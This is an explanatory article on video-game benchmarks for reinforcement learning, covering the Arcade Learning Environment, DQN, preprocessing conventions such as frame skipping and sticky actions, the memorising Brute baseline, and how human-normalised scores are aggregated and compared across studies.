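# Video-game benchmarks for reinforcement learning: what Atari, Montezuma's Revenge and first-person games measure, and where results fail to transfer

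## Video games as tests of learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers need common problems on which to compare these programs, and many of those problems are video games. In one of the most used collections, programs play several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, through software called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE).

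Good results on these games are often treated as evidence of more than skill at the games. Castro (2025) observes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that when researchers compare a new algorithm with older ones on the ALE, they imply that the stronger performer would also do better on other problems of interest. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the games measure and what they expect to carry over.

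### Breakout as a decision problem

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. In reinforcement learning, the player is a program called the agent, which chooses actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The environment is the game and the software that connects it to the agent. At each step the agent picks an action, such as moving left or right, and the environment returns a new screen and a reward, normally the change in score. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game.

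A reinforcement learning agent isn't told which move was right. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. A reward may arrive long after the decision that earned it. The agent's choices also determine what it experiences next, so a Breakout agent that never returns the ball never sees the game with half the wall gone.

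The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A state of Breakout would include the ball's position, speed and direction, the paddle's position, and the remaining bricks and lives. An agent that observes all of this needs no memory to play well.

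A single screen does not have the Markov property, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. When the agent receives only such an observation instead of the full state, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and earlier observations can matter. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) formally restored the Markov property by treating the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state. In practice, its agent received the last four frames, enough to show the direction of a moving ball. Interface choices, such as how many frames the agent sees and how many frames each action lasts, are as much a part of the problem as the game itself.

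A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, which on Atari is usually the game score. Most agents, however, learn to maximise a slightly different quantity, the discounted return from the present step $t$ to the last step $T$:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a brick hit 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a brick hit now, and a brick hit 500 steps from now is worth less than 0.01. An Atari agent typically decides fifteen times a second, so 500 steps is only about half a minute of play.

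Agents therefore train to maximise discounted scores, while researchers report undiscounted ones. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) defend this mismatch as practical, since agents generally reach higher undiscounted scores when they train on discounted ones, because discounting discourages them from putting off scoring. Castro is less comfortable with the mismatch because the best policy depends on $\gamma$, and he asks researchers to state the discounts they used in training and evaluation.

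The score is an imperfect measure of how well an agent plays. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes maximise it by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human player would consider the aim of the game. In the first ALE experiments, a policy of doing nothing beat every learning agent at Tennis, because a player who never serves loses no points.

To choose well, an agent needs to estimate the results of its actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. The action value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. In Breakout, as the ball drops towards the left-hand corner, moving left has a high action value and moving right a low one, although neither move earns anything immediately. An agent that had the action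 values of the best possible policy could play optimally by taking the action with the highest value at every step.

### From Q-learning to the deep Q-network

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan set out in a 1992 paper, estimates those best action values from experience. It rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate with what it has just seen and moves part of the way:

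$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update shifts the estimate toward the new value. Suppose the agent rates a move at 0.5, the ball then breaks a brick worth 1, and the best action in the next state is rated 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new value is $1 + 0.99 \times 0.6 = 1.594$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.61. Over many repetitions, the value of breaking a brick spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

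For a small problem the estimates fit in a table. Atari games are far too large for one. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, but 1,024 bits can take $2^{1024}$ configurations, and even though any one game reaches a minute fraction of them, a table would treat two nearly identical screens as unrelated. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the screen and puts out an estimate for every available action. Learning runs in a loop:

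1. The software converts the last four frames to small greyscale images, 84 by 84 pixels, and feeds them to the network.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability epsilon it takes a random one (epsilon-greedy exploration). Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
3. The agent stores what happened (screens before, action, reward, screens after) in a memory that covers the most recent million frames.
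4. It draws 32 stored experiences at random, computes the Q-learning target for each, and adjusts the network's weights so that the estimates move towards the targets.

The random draw in the last step is called experience replay. Successive frames are almost identical, so an agent that learned from them in order would keep adapting to whatever it was doing at the time. In *From Pixels to Actions*, an account of the enlarged DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* that year, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that performance deteriorated severely when they switched replay off. The 2015 version also computed its targets with a second copy of the network, which it updated less often, so that the targets did not shift with every update to the main network.

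In 2013 the agent trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games. At Breakout it averaged 168 points, against 1.2 for random play, 6 for the best earlier learning method and 31 for an expert human. At the submarine game Seaquest, the same algorithm scored 1,705 and the human 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the gap to the game's need for long-term strategy. In 2015 the enlarged version beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and passed 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half of the 49. At Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and send the ball through to knock out bricks from behind.

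DQN's breadth did more for its reputation than any one score. The researchers used the same network design and settings on all 49 games, but the weights, which hold what the agent has learned, differed from game to game. The 2013 network had one output for each action a game allows, and that number ranged from 4 to 18 across the seven games it was tested on, so a network trained on one game might not fit another.

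### Why researchers chose Atari

The ALE predates DQN and was meant from the start to test general competence. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012; journal version 2013), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues wanted a test for algorithms that work across many tasks without being tailored to any of them. They argued that a few adjustable toy problems could not provide one, because researchers end up fitting their methods to the problems and the results hide how much expert effort it takes to apply an algorithm to a new one.

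"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" calls for test problems that are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble what an agent might face in practice, and made by an independent party. Atari games met all three conditions reasonably well. Companies had released more than 500 of them, from shooters to puzzles, and had designed them to challenge people. The games also ran quickly, since an emulator could produce up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 on the console. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) uses such an emulator to turn each game into a reinforcement learning problem, reading the score and detecting when the game has ended.

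The main argument for using video games as tests is that people outside reinforcement learning research designed them. Researchers supplied most of the tasks in the reinforcement learning competitions of the time, and Bellemare and colleagues complained that these tasks mirrored what the field was already working on. Nobody designed Breakout to suit Q-learning. Researchers can still influence the results, though, because they decide which games to include, what counts as reward and what the agent receives as input.

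Bellemare and colleagues also proposed a safeguard against fitting methods to the test games. They tuned their algorithms on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then froze the settings and evaluated on 50 others chosen at random from 123 eligible titles. They wrote that researchers would ideally run the test games only once. The agent still learns each test game from scratch, but researchers can't keep adjusting settings such as the learning rate or the exploration rate until its scores on those games look good.

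One of their methods, DISCO, tried to detect objects on the screen and sort them into classes. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones, so the tuning games alone would have made it look far better than it was. BASS, which simply recorded which colours appeared where, scored significantly better than DISCO on 48 of the 55 games and worse on 5.

Later researchers often departed from the plan. By 2017, Machado and colleagues found that researchers applied the split inconsistently. Some groups chose settings on the entire suite, and others tuned for each game separately. Castro wrote in 2025 that the split had become even less common, and that researchers usually tune and report on a single set of games. When they do, a high score may partly reflect how well the settings fit those particular games.

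Even so, the suite remains in use. Castro reports a general sense that it has become "saturated", since some agents now exceed human scores after about two hours of play. However, in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested agents on ten of the suite's hardest games, where progress has been slow, and found that all of the agents struggled. They know of no agent that has achieved a positive return in Pitfall! while learning from a single running copy of the game. *AtariBench* (2026) uses 20 Atari games to evaluate vision-language models, which take in images and text.

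Among the hard Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge has become the standard test of exploration, because a player must make about 70 correct decisions in a row to reach the key in the first room. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) adapted the first-person shooter Doom so that agents could play it from the screen image, on the grounds that Atari's flat, third-person worlds look little like the real one. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) introduced a similar platform built on the Quake III Arena engine, in which agents navigate mazes, gather fruit and tag opponents with lasers.

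### What can transfer

When researchers ask whether a benchmark result transfers, they may mean a trained policy, a set of hyperparameters or a ranking of algorithms.

To test whether a trained policy transfers, researchers change the game, for example by rearranging the bricks in Breakout, and let the same network play without further training. Ordinary Atari scores give almost no information about transfer because the agent is trained and tested on the same game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues criticised common benchmarks for this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They built CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically, so that researchers could test agents on levels they had never played, and found a surprising amount of overfitting to the training levels.

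Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the discount factor. When they are transferred, the agent starts again with fresh weights and keeps only these settings. They may be reused on another game, which is the case the ALE's split was meant to cover, or on the same game with a different amount of training. Atari experiments range from 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play, to 200 million, about 38 days of continuous play, and a learning rate that suits one amount may not suit the other. Transferring hyperparameters is harder outside games. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that someone who wants to control a physical system usually has no collection of similar systems on which to tune first.

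A team with a new problem might discard the trained weights, retune every setting and still use Atari results to decide which algorithm to try. This requires only that the algorithms' ranking carry over to the new problem. The ranking can change even on Atari itself. Castro recounts that SimPLe's inventors reported that it outperformed Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, when both had only a short training budget. Another group then tuned Rainbow properly for that budget, and it performed significantly better.

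Training settings, trained policies and rankings of algorithms can each transfer to new problems, and success with one is little evidence of success with the other two. DQN's settings worked on 49 games, but that is no evidence that a network trained on Breakout could play Seaquest. Two algorithms could keep the same ranking on every new problem even if both needed retuning each time. A policy could cope with any rearrangement of Breakout's bricks even if the settings used to train it failed at Pong.

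## How an Atari game is turned into a decision problem

An Atari emulator takes in joystick signals and puts out screens. Researchers have to decide what counts as an observation, an action and a reward, and how long each decision lasts. They make these choices in several layers of software. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs games on an open-source emulator called Stella, and most researchers use the ALE through another library, such as Gymnasium, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL or Dopamine, which has its own options. Two groups can therefore both report a Breakout score after training their agents on different decision problems.

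### One agent step

Suppose the agent chooses to move the paddle left. Under the most common settings, four things happen before it chooses again:

1. The ALE repeats the action for four frames (frame skipping).
2. The software combines the last two of those frames into one image, keeping the larger of the two values at each pixel (max-pooling).
3. It turns the image grey, shrinks it and stacks it with the three images from the previous steps (frame stacking).
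4. It adds up the points scored during the four frames and limits the total to between -1 and 1 (reward clipping).

Frame skipping makes learning easier because the agent makes a quarter as many decisions, and faster because the network, which takes far more computation than the emulator, runs only once every four frames. The number four is a convention. Bellemare and colleagues had their agents act every five frames, and DeepMind's researchers changed this to four for DQN.

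Max-pooling is used because hardware limits led some games to draw certain objects only on every other frame. The slow-fading phosphor of 1970s televisions hid the gaps from players, but the emulator's frames have no such afterglow. An agent that received only frames 4, 8, 12 and so on would never see an object drawn only on odd-numbered frames.

The "last four frames" that DQN receives are therefore four images taken at intervals, not four consecutive screens. If we number the emulator's frames from 1 to 16, the images combine frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. Together they cover a little under a quarter of a second. After repeated readings, the blogger danieltakeshi found both DQN papers ambiguous on this point (*Frame skipping and preprocessing for deep Q networks on Atari 2600 games*, 2016).

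Atari games score on very different scales. Clipping puts their rewards in a common range, so researchers can use one learning rate for all the games. However, as Castro notes, the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. In Breakout, bricks in the top rows are worth seven points and bricks in the bottom rows one point, but an agent trained with clipped rewards receives 1 for either. Machado and colleagues describe an alternative from the early ALE experiments, which divided every reward by the first non-zero reward the agent received. This preserves the proportions between rewards but assumes that the first one is typical of the game.

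Researchers still report the raw score. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, trains on clipped rewards but reports all its results in unclipped points. Clipping, like discounting, therefore makes the agent's objective differ from the published measure. Castro recommends using the same evaluation discount, normally 1 on the ALE, for every algorithm in a comparison, even if their training discounts differ.

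Frame skipping also changes how quickly rewards are discounted over playing time, because the discount applies to each decision, not each frame. At four frames per decision, 100 decisions take 6.7 seconds of play, and at five frames they take 8.3 seconds. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* acted once every 16 frames, because the researchers combined an environment that already skipped four frames with a wrapper that repeated each action for four environment steps. At that rate, 100 decisions take almost 27 seconds. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only "frame skip 4" in two places in the code could easily miss it.

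### Why one screen is not a state

A single Breakout screen doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Max-pooling two frames doesn't help, because a ball that moved from column 78 to 80 produces the same combined image as one that moved from 80 to 78.

The stack helps by showing the direction and speed of moving objects through the order and spacing of their positions. If a ball moves two pixels sideways per frame, the four stacked steps might show it in columns 56, 64, 72 and 80 when it moves right, and in columns 104, 96, 88 and 80 when it moves left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stacking as a short-term memory that spares the network from having to carry information forward. However, this memory doesn't include anything that left the screen more than a quarter of a second ago.

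Castro concludes from this that researchers should treat the ALE as a POMDP. A single screen doesn't contain enough information to act well, so the screens can't serve as the states of a decision problem in which joystick positions are the actions and the emulator is the transition rule. Castro instead treats each image as an observation, and pooling and stacking as ways to compensate for what a single observation leaves out. He adds that this may matter for methods that learn a model of the environment, especially when their theory depends on access to the true state.

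He also supports the argument with an experiment, training DQN in the Dopamine implementation with different amounts of frame skipping and frame stacking. He used Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to predict results on the whole suite, ran five seeds per setting, and plotted the mean with 95% confidence intervals. Skipping and stacking both had a large effect on performance. I put more weight on the stacking result, because a longer skip also gives the agent coarser control, so its effect may not come from missing information.

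The emulator does have a true state. Machado and colleagues point out that the console's memory and the joystick input together determine what happens next. An agent that read the memory instead of the screen would face an ordinary MDP and would not need to remember past observations. Bellemare and colleagues tried this with one of their early learning agents and were surprised that it did no better overall than agents working from images. It scored 44 at Boxing, against 16 for the best image-based method, but 3,281 at H.E.R.O., against 6,459. They suggested that the screen carries structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits.

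### Actions, starting positions and lost lives

The Atari joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button, which gives 18 actions. Many games use only a few of them, so the ALE offers a "minimal action set" for each game. For Breakout, it has four actions: left, right, fire and do nothing. Neither Bellemare and colleagues nor Machado and colleagues used these sets in their experiments, so their agents had to learn which actions had any effect. Most libraries now use the minimal sets by default.

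A minimal action set gives the agent information about the game before it starts to learn and makes random exploration more efficient. Castro trained DQN with and without minimal sets, using five seeds for each, and found that the choice had a large effect on reported performance. The ALE also simplifies the controls of Pong and Breakout. Players originally used a paddle, a dial that turns smoothly, but the ALE reduces its movement to discrete steps left and right.

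Without added randomness, every episode would begin identically. DeepMind's researchers had the software take a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30, at the start of each episode, so that the agent began playing at slightly different points in the game. All the main libraries have kept 30 as the default maximum.

Where an episode should end is more contentious. Breakout gives the player five lives, and by default the ALE ends the episode when the last one is gone. The 2015 DQN trained on episodes that ended at every lost life but was evaluated on whole games. This changes the Q-learning target. If the episode continues after a lost life, the next state has a new ball and is worth almost as much as the previous one, so the agent has little incentive to avoid losing the ball. If the episode ends there, the target includes no future value, and the agent learns to avoid losing the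 ball.

An agent whose training episodes end at each lost life treats every life as its last, so it can't learn when losing one is worthwhile. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared this rule with ending episodes only at game over, using five runs of each. Ending at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games, sometimes dramatically, though the difference was smaller for DQN than for its successors. They also cite earlier work in which the rule hurt performance in other games. Machado and colleagues recommend against it, partly for that reason and partly because the number of lives is game-specific information that a general agent shouldn't need.

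Their advice has had mixed success. In 2025 experiments with five seeds, Castro again found that ending an episode at a lost life has a large effect on DQN. He complains that the default differs between libraries, with Dopamine and Gymnasium leaving the rule off and CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 turning it on. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) calls the rule the standard Atari convention.

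Episodes also have a time limit. The ALE's default is 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, but Bellemare et al. and Machado et al. stopped after 18,000 frames, or five minutes. An agent that never dies and scores at a steady rate would score six times as much under the longer limit.

### Determinism and the Brute

The original console had no source of randomness. In almost all games, the same actions from the same starting point produce the same screens and score, and the ALE ensures that the starting point is always the same. An agent could therefore do well by memorising one good sequence of button presses and replaying it without looking at the screen. This is an open-loop policy, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what is happening in the game.

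Some of the researchers behind the ALE built an algorithm called the Brute to show how far memorisation can go. It treats each complete history of actions and screens since the start of the game as a separate state, rather than trying to recognise situations. It stores these histories in a tree whose branches are the actions it has tried. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once from a given history shows exactly what it leads to.

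After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the end, updating the value of every action it took. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the value of a history is the best total reward the Brute has achieved from there. In the next episode it follows the best path found so far, with occasional random actions to look for a better one. The random actions become rarer at points it has visited often, which pushes the search towards the later parts of the game.

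Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that they combined with fixed, hand-designed image features. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames on the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had used for tuning. Scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes, with 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and 5 for DQN. The table gives results for the Brute and DQN, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions, the form of randomness that Machado and colleagues introduced.

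| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. It did badly at Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road. In an earlier comparison with a different evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A high score in the deterministic ALE therefore did not prove that an agent had learned to respond to the game.

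Random "do nothing" starts don't fix this, because they change where the episode begins but the game is still deterministic from then on. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the delayed start has no effect.

### Sticky actions

With sticky actions, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If the agent chooses action $a$, the action $A_t$ that the emulator executes at frame $t$ is

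$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues set the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25. At every frame, including those inside a skip, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability $\varsigma$ until the new action takes effect. The new action takes effect exactly $k$ frames late with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$, so it is on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. The chance that it fails to take effect in all four frames of a step is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%.

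Delays this small barely affect an agent that watches the screen, because it can correct for them at its next decision, but they ruin a memorised sequence of actions. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3%. The Brute almost never returns to the histories it has stored, and its score at Asterix fell by 96%.

Machado and colleagues wanted to avoid making the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism when they introduced sticky actions, and they largely succeeded. Across 60 games, they observed lower scores for DQN and Sarsa(λ) only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. But in the five-game comparison, Sarsa(λ) also lost nearly a fifth of its score in both Asterix and Space Invaders.

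Other kinds of randomness have bigger drawbacks. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be fatal in a game such as Q\*bert, where a single wrong hop takes the character off the edge of a pyramid. Starting from random points in a human's game makes scores hard to compare, since an agent that starts halfway through a Pong match can't score the full 21 points. Random frame skips, which OpenAI's Gym library used, vary how long each action lasts, but the agent can't choose a new action until the current one ends. With sticky actions, an agent that has chosen a bad move in Q\*bert can switch to "do nothing" and will probably stop in time. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) compares sticky actions to the imperfect timing of a human player, who can't reliably press a button on an exact frame.

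With sticky actions, the next state also depends on the last executed action, which the screen doesn't show, so the agent faces one more piece of hidden information. The randomness affects only what the agent's actions can influence, as *STORI* (2025) points out in its classification of random environments. An enemy whose movements don't depend on the player will still follow the same path in every game.

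Researchers have not settled on sticky actions as a standard. *First return, then explore* (2020) reported that many recent papers still relied on random starts alone, and it tested its own agent with both. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE, still supplies two main versions of each game. One has no sticky actions and no built-in frame skip, and the other has a stickiness of 0.25 and a skip of four. The foundation warns users to check these settings before they compare training curves. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of Atari games, leaves sticky actions off and ends episodes at a lost life, although Machado and colleagues advised the opposite on both.

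Such differences can accompany a change in which algorithm scores highest. Castro and colleagues ran DQN and three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN, first with the settings from each algorithm's original publication and then with a single common set, which included sticky actions and ended episodes only when the game was over. On Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led under the common ones. On Space Invaders, the algorithms' relative performance did not change. The common set also altered exploration rates and other hyperparameters, so the experiment can't show which change moved the ranking. When the researchers varied only sticky actions, turning them on usually lowered scores, but Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN.

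### Continuous joysticks

The 18 discrete actions limit which algorithms can be tested on the benchmark. Many algorithms, especially those for robotics, output continuous quantities such as a force or an angle, and their developers have mostly tested them on simulated robots instead of Atari. Farebrother and Castro (2024) built *CALE*, a continuous version of the ALE, so that both kinds of algorithm could play the same games.

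This version changes only the agent's controls, not the game. The agent chooses how far to push the stick (from 0 to 1), in which direction (an angle), and a value for the fire button (from 0 to 1). The software then uses a threshold to convert these numbers into one of the original 18 events. A push counts as "right" only if it goes past the threshold to the right, and as "up and right" only if it goes past the threshold in both directions. At a threshold of 0.9 the diagonals become impossible, because a full diagonal push reaches only about 0.71 in each direction. Farebrother and Castro used 0.5, since higher thresholds gave worse results.

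They tested Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous control, on 60 games with 200 million frames of training and sticky actions. Overall it did far worse than DQN did with discrete actions, and far worse than a version of Rainbow adapted to short training when both had only 400,000 frames. SAC beat DQN at Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede, matched it at Pong and Boxing, and lost to it at Breakout and Space Invaders.

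This is weak evidence that continuous control is poorly suited to Atari. Farebrother and Castro think the most likely explanation is that researchers had tuned DQN and Rainbow specifically for the ALE, whereas nobody had tuned SAC for the new version. SAC's initial settings also biased it towards pushing right. A discrete version of SAC did even worse on the ordinary ALE than the continuous version of SAC did on the new one, so the continuous controls are not obviously to blame. Minimal action sets, which the continuous ALE can't offer, did not appear to explain the differences between games.

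The standard ALE now offers optional continuous actions, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Interface* documents, although Castro noted in 2025 that they did not yet cover the paddles of Pong and Breakout. *Physical Atari* replaces the software joystick with an ordinary Atari controller, which a robot moves according to the agent's choices while an ALE game runs on a five-inch display.

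## How scores on many games become one ranking

An agent tested on 57 Atari games gets a score for each game, and the scales differ from game to game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) reports that scores run from -21 to 21 in Pong and can reach 999,900 in Chopper Command. An average of the two games' raw scores would depend almost entirely on Chopper Command. Researchers therefore rescale each score, combine the rescaled scores into one number per algorithm, and rank the algorithms by that number.

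### Human-normalised scores

The usual rescaling compares the agent with two reference players, one that presses buttons at random and one human:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

After normalization, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so an agent that averages 16.1 gets (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 0.5. Some papers multiply the result by 100 and report percentages. Many researchers take the random and human scores from the same published list, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduces for 26 games.

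A normalised point doesn't represent the same amount of skill in every game. A perfect 21-0 win at Pong gives a normalised score of only 1.18, because the human player averaged 14.6. At Boxing the human averaged 12.1, so an agent that reaches the maximum of 100 gets 8.3. Mastering Boxing can therefore raise an algorithm's suite average far more than mastering Pong.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

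The mean is the sum of the normalised scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the scores that remain after removing the lowest and highest quarters.

In the table below, the reference scores are real and the two algorithms are invented.

| Game | Random | Human | A, raw | A, normalised | B, raw | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
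| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 290 | 10.0 | 21.9 | 0.7 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 6,845 | 0.8 | 11,821 | 1.4 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 17.8 | 0.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 100 | 0.0 | 4,267 | 0.1 |
| **Mean** | | | | **2.36** | | 0.86 |
| **Median** | | | | **0.8** | | 0.7 |
| **IQM** | | | | 0.6 | | **0.9** |

A wins on the mean and the median, and B wins on the IQM. A quarter of five scores is 1.25, so the IQM here drops one score at each end and averages the middle three. B also scores higher in four of the five games. A's lead on the mean comes entirely from Breakout, which contributes 2.0 of A's mean of 2.36. A leads on the median because the median compares A's score at Asterix with B's score at Breakout. A's median would not change if its scores at Freeway and Seaquest both rose to 0.7.

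The same thing happens with real results. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares several algorithms, including a new one of the same name, on 26 games with five seeds each. The new algorithm beats the older SPR on the mean (0.93 to 0.65) but loses on the median (0.34 to 0.42) and, narrowly, on the IQM (0.42 to 0.43). Boxing alone accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the means. NASDAQ scored 75 there and SPR 38, a difference of about three normalised points because the human reference score is so low.

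Single games can distort the mean even more when training is long. In the 57-game results of *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025), the best agent averaged 52,444 points at James Bond. Random play scores 29 and the human 303, so the agent's normalised score is about 191. An agent with that score at James Bond and a normalised score of zero in every other game would have a mean of 3.4, more than three times the human level.

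Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. It averages the middle half of the scores from all runs, which number 130 with five seeds on each of 26 games. An outlier game like James Bond hardly moves the IQM, but unlike the median it falls sharply if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games. However, it discards an algorithm's worst failures along with its best results. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the mean when the aim is to find an algorithm that works reliably on every problem, because the mean includes the worst results.

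Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the optimality gap, which measures how far scores fall short of a target, usually 1. Scores above the target count the same as the target itself, so a very high score on Breakout can't make up for a low score on Seaquest.

### Two training budgets and the current scores

Researchers usually compare algorithms after either 200 million frames of training (50 million agent steps, or about 38 days of play) or 400,000 frames (100,000 agent steps, or just under two hours). The shorter benchmark, Atari 100k, tests sample efficiency, meaning how well an agent learns from little experience.

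Atari 100k uses only 26 games, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. This is only roughly right, because the 26 include Freeway, Pong and Private Eye, which are among the ten hard games that Lintunen and Machado used.

In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues reported an IQM of 0.96 on Atari 100k, close to the human reference. They started from BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 descendant of DQN with a much larger network, which scored 0.84 in their tests. Their version trains five BBF networks side by side and averages their value estimates. When they instead widened BBF's network to about the same total size, the IQM fell to 0.72. The five-network version beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games and took about eight times as much GPU time, which Atari 100k allows because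 it limits an agent's experience but not its computation.

The 0.96 isn't a record for the benchmark. Feigenbaum and colleagues updated the networks twice per agent step to save computation, but BBF does best with eight updates per step and had already passed the human reference with that setting in 2023. The 2026 comparison also leaves out agents that plan with a learned model of the game, such as EfficientZero V2.

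Scores are much higher at 200 million frames. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reported an IQM of 7.36 for its agent, BTR, against 1.85 for Rainbow and 0.77 for DQN. In December 2025, Clark and colleagues improved BTR's IQM by 35.6% by adding a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The two results can't be multiplied to get an IQM of about 10, because the 2024 figures use each agent's highest score during training, whereas Clark and colleagues used the score at the end. Their agent came close to the strongest published ones, such as DreamerV3 and MEME, with much less training time.

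The results are very different on the ten hard games. Lintunen and Machado trained their agent, Wayfarer, for the same 200 million frames and reported an IQM of 0.65 in October 2026. Wayfarer beat Rainbow and IQN and matched DreamerV3. Its median was 0.69 and its mean 0.54. Here the mean is the lowest of the three because a few very poor results pull it down and no very high ones offset them.

### How much of a lead is luck

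Two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can end with very different scores, because each starts from different random weights and explores differently. Researchers typically run an algorithm three to ten times per game, so part of one algorithm's reported lead over another may be luck. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the average score that unlimited runs would produce.

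Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing it with a stratified bootstrap. For a study with five seeds on each of 26 games, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each game, draw five runs at random from the five available, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Compute the IQM of the resulting 130 scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

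If a different draw of the same runs often gives a noticeably different IQM, the interval is wide, and a small lead means little.

To see how much published rankings had depended on luck, Agarwal and colleagues ran five Atari 100k algorithms 100 times on each game, then drew small groups of those runs to simulate papers that had only a few. The medians varied widely between groups, and some published medians were severe over- or underestimates. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better.

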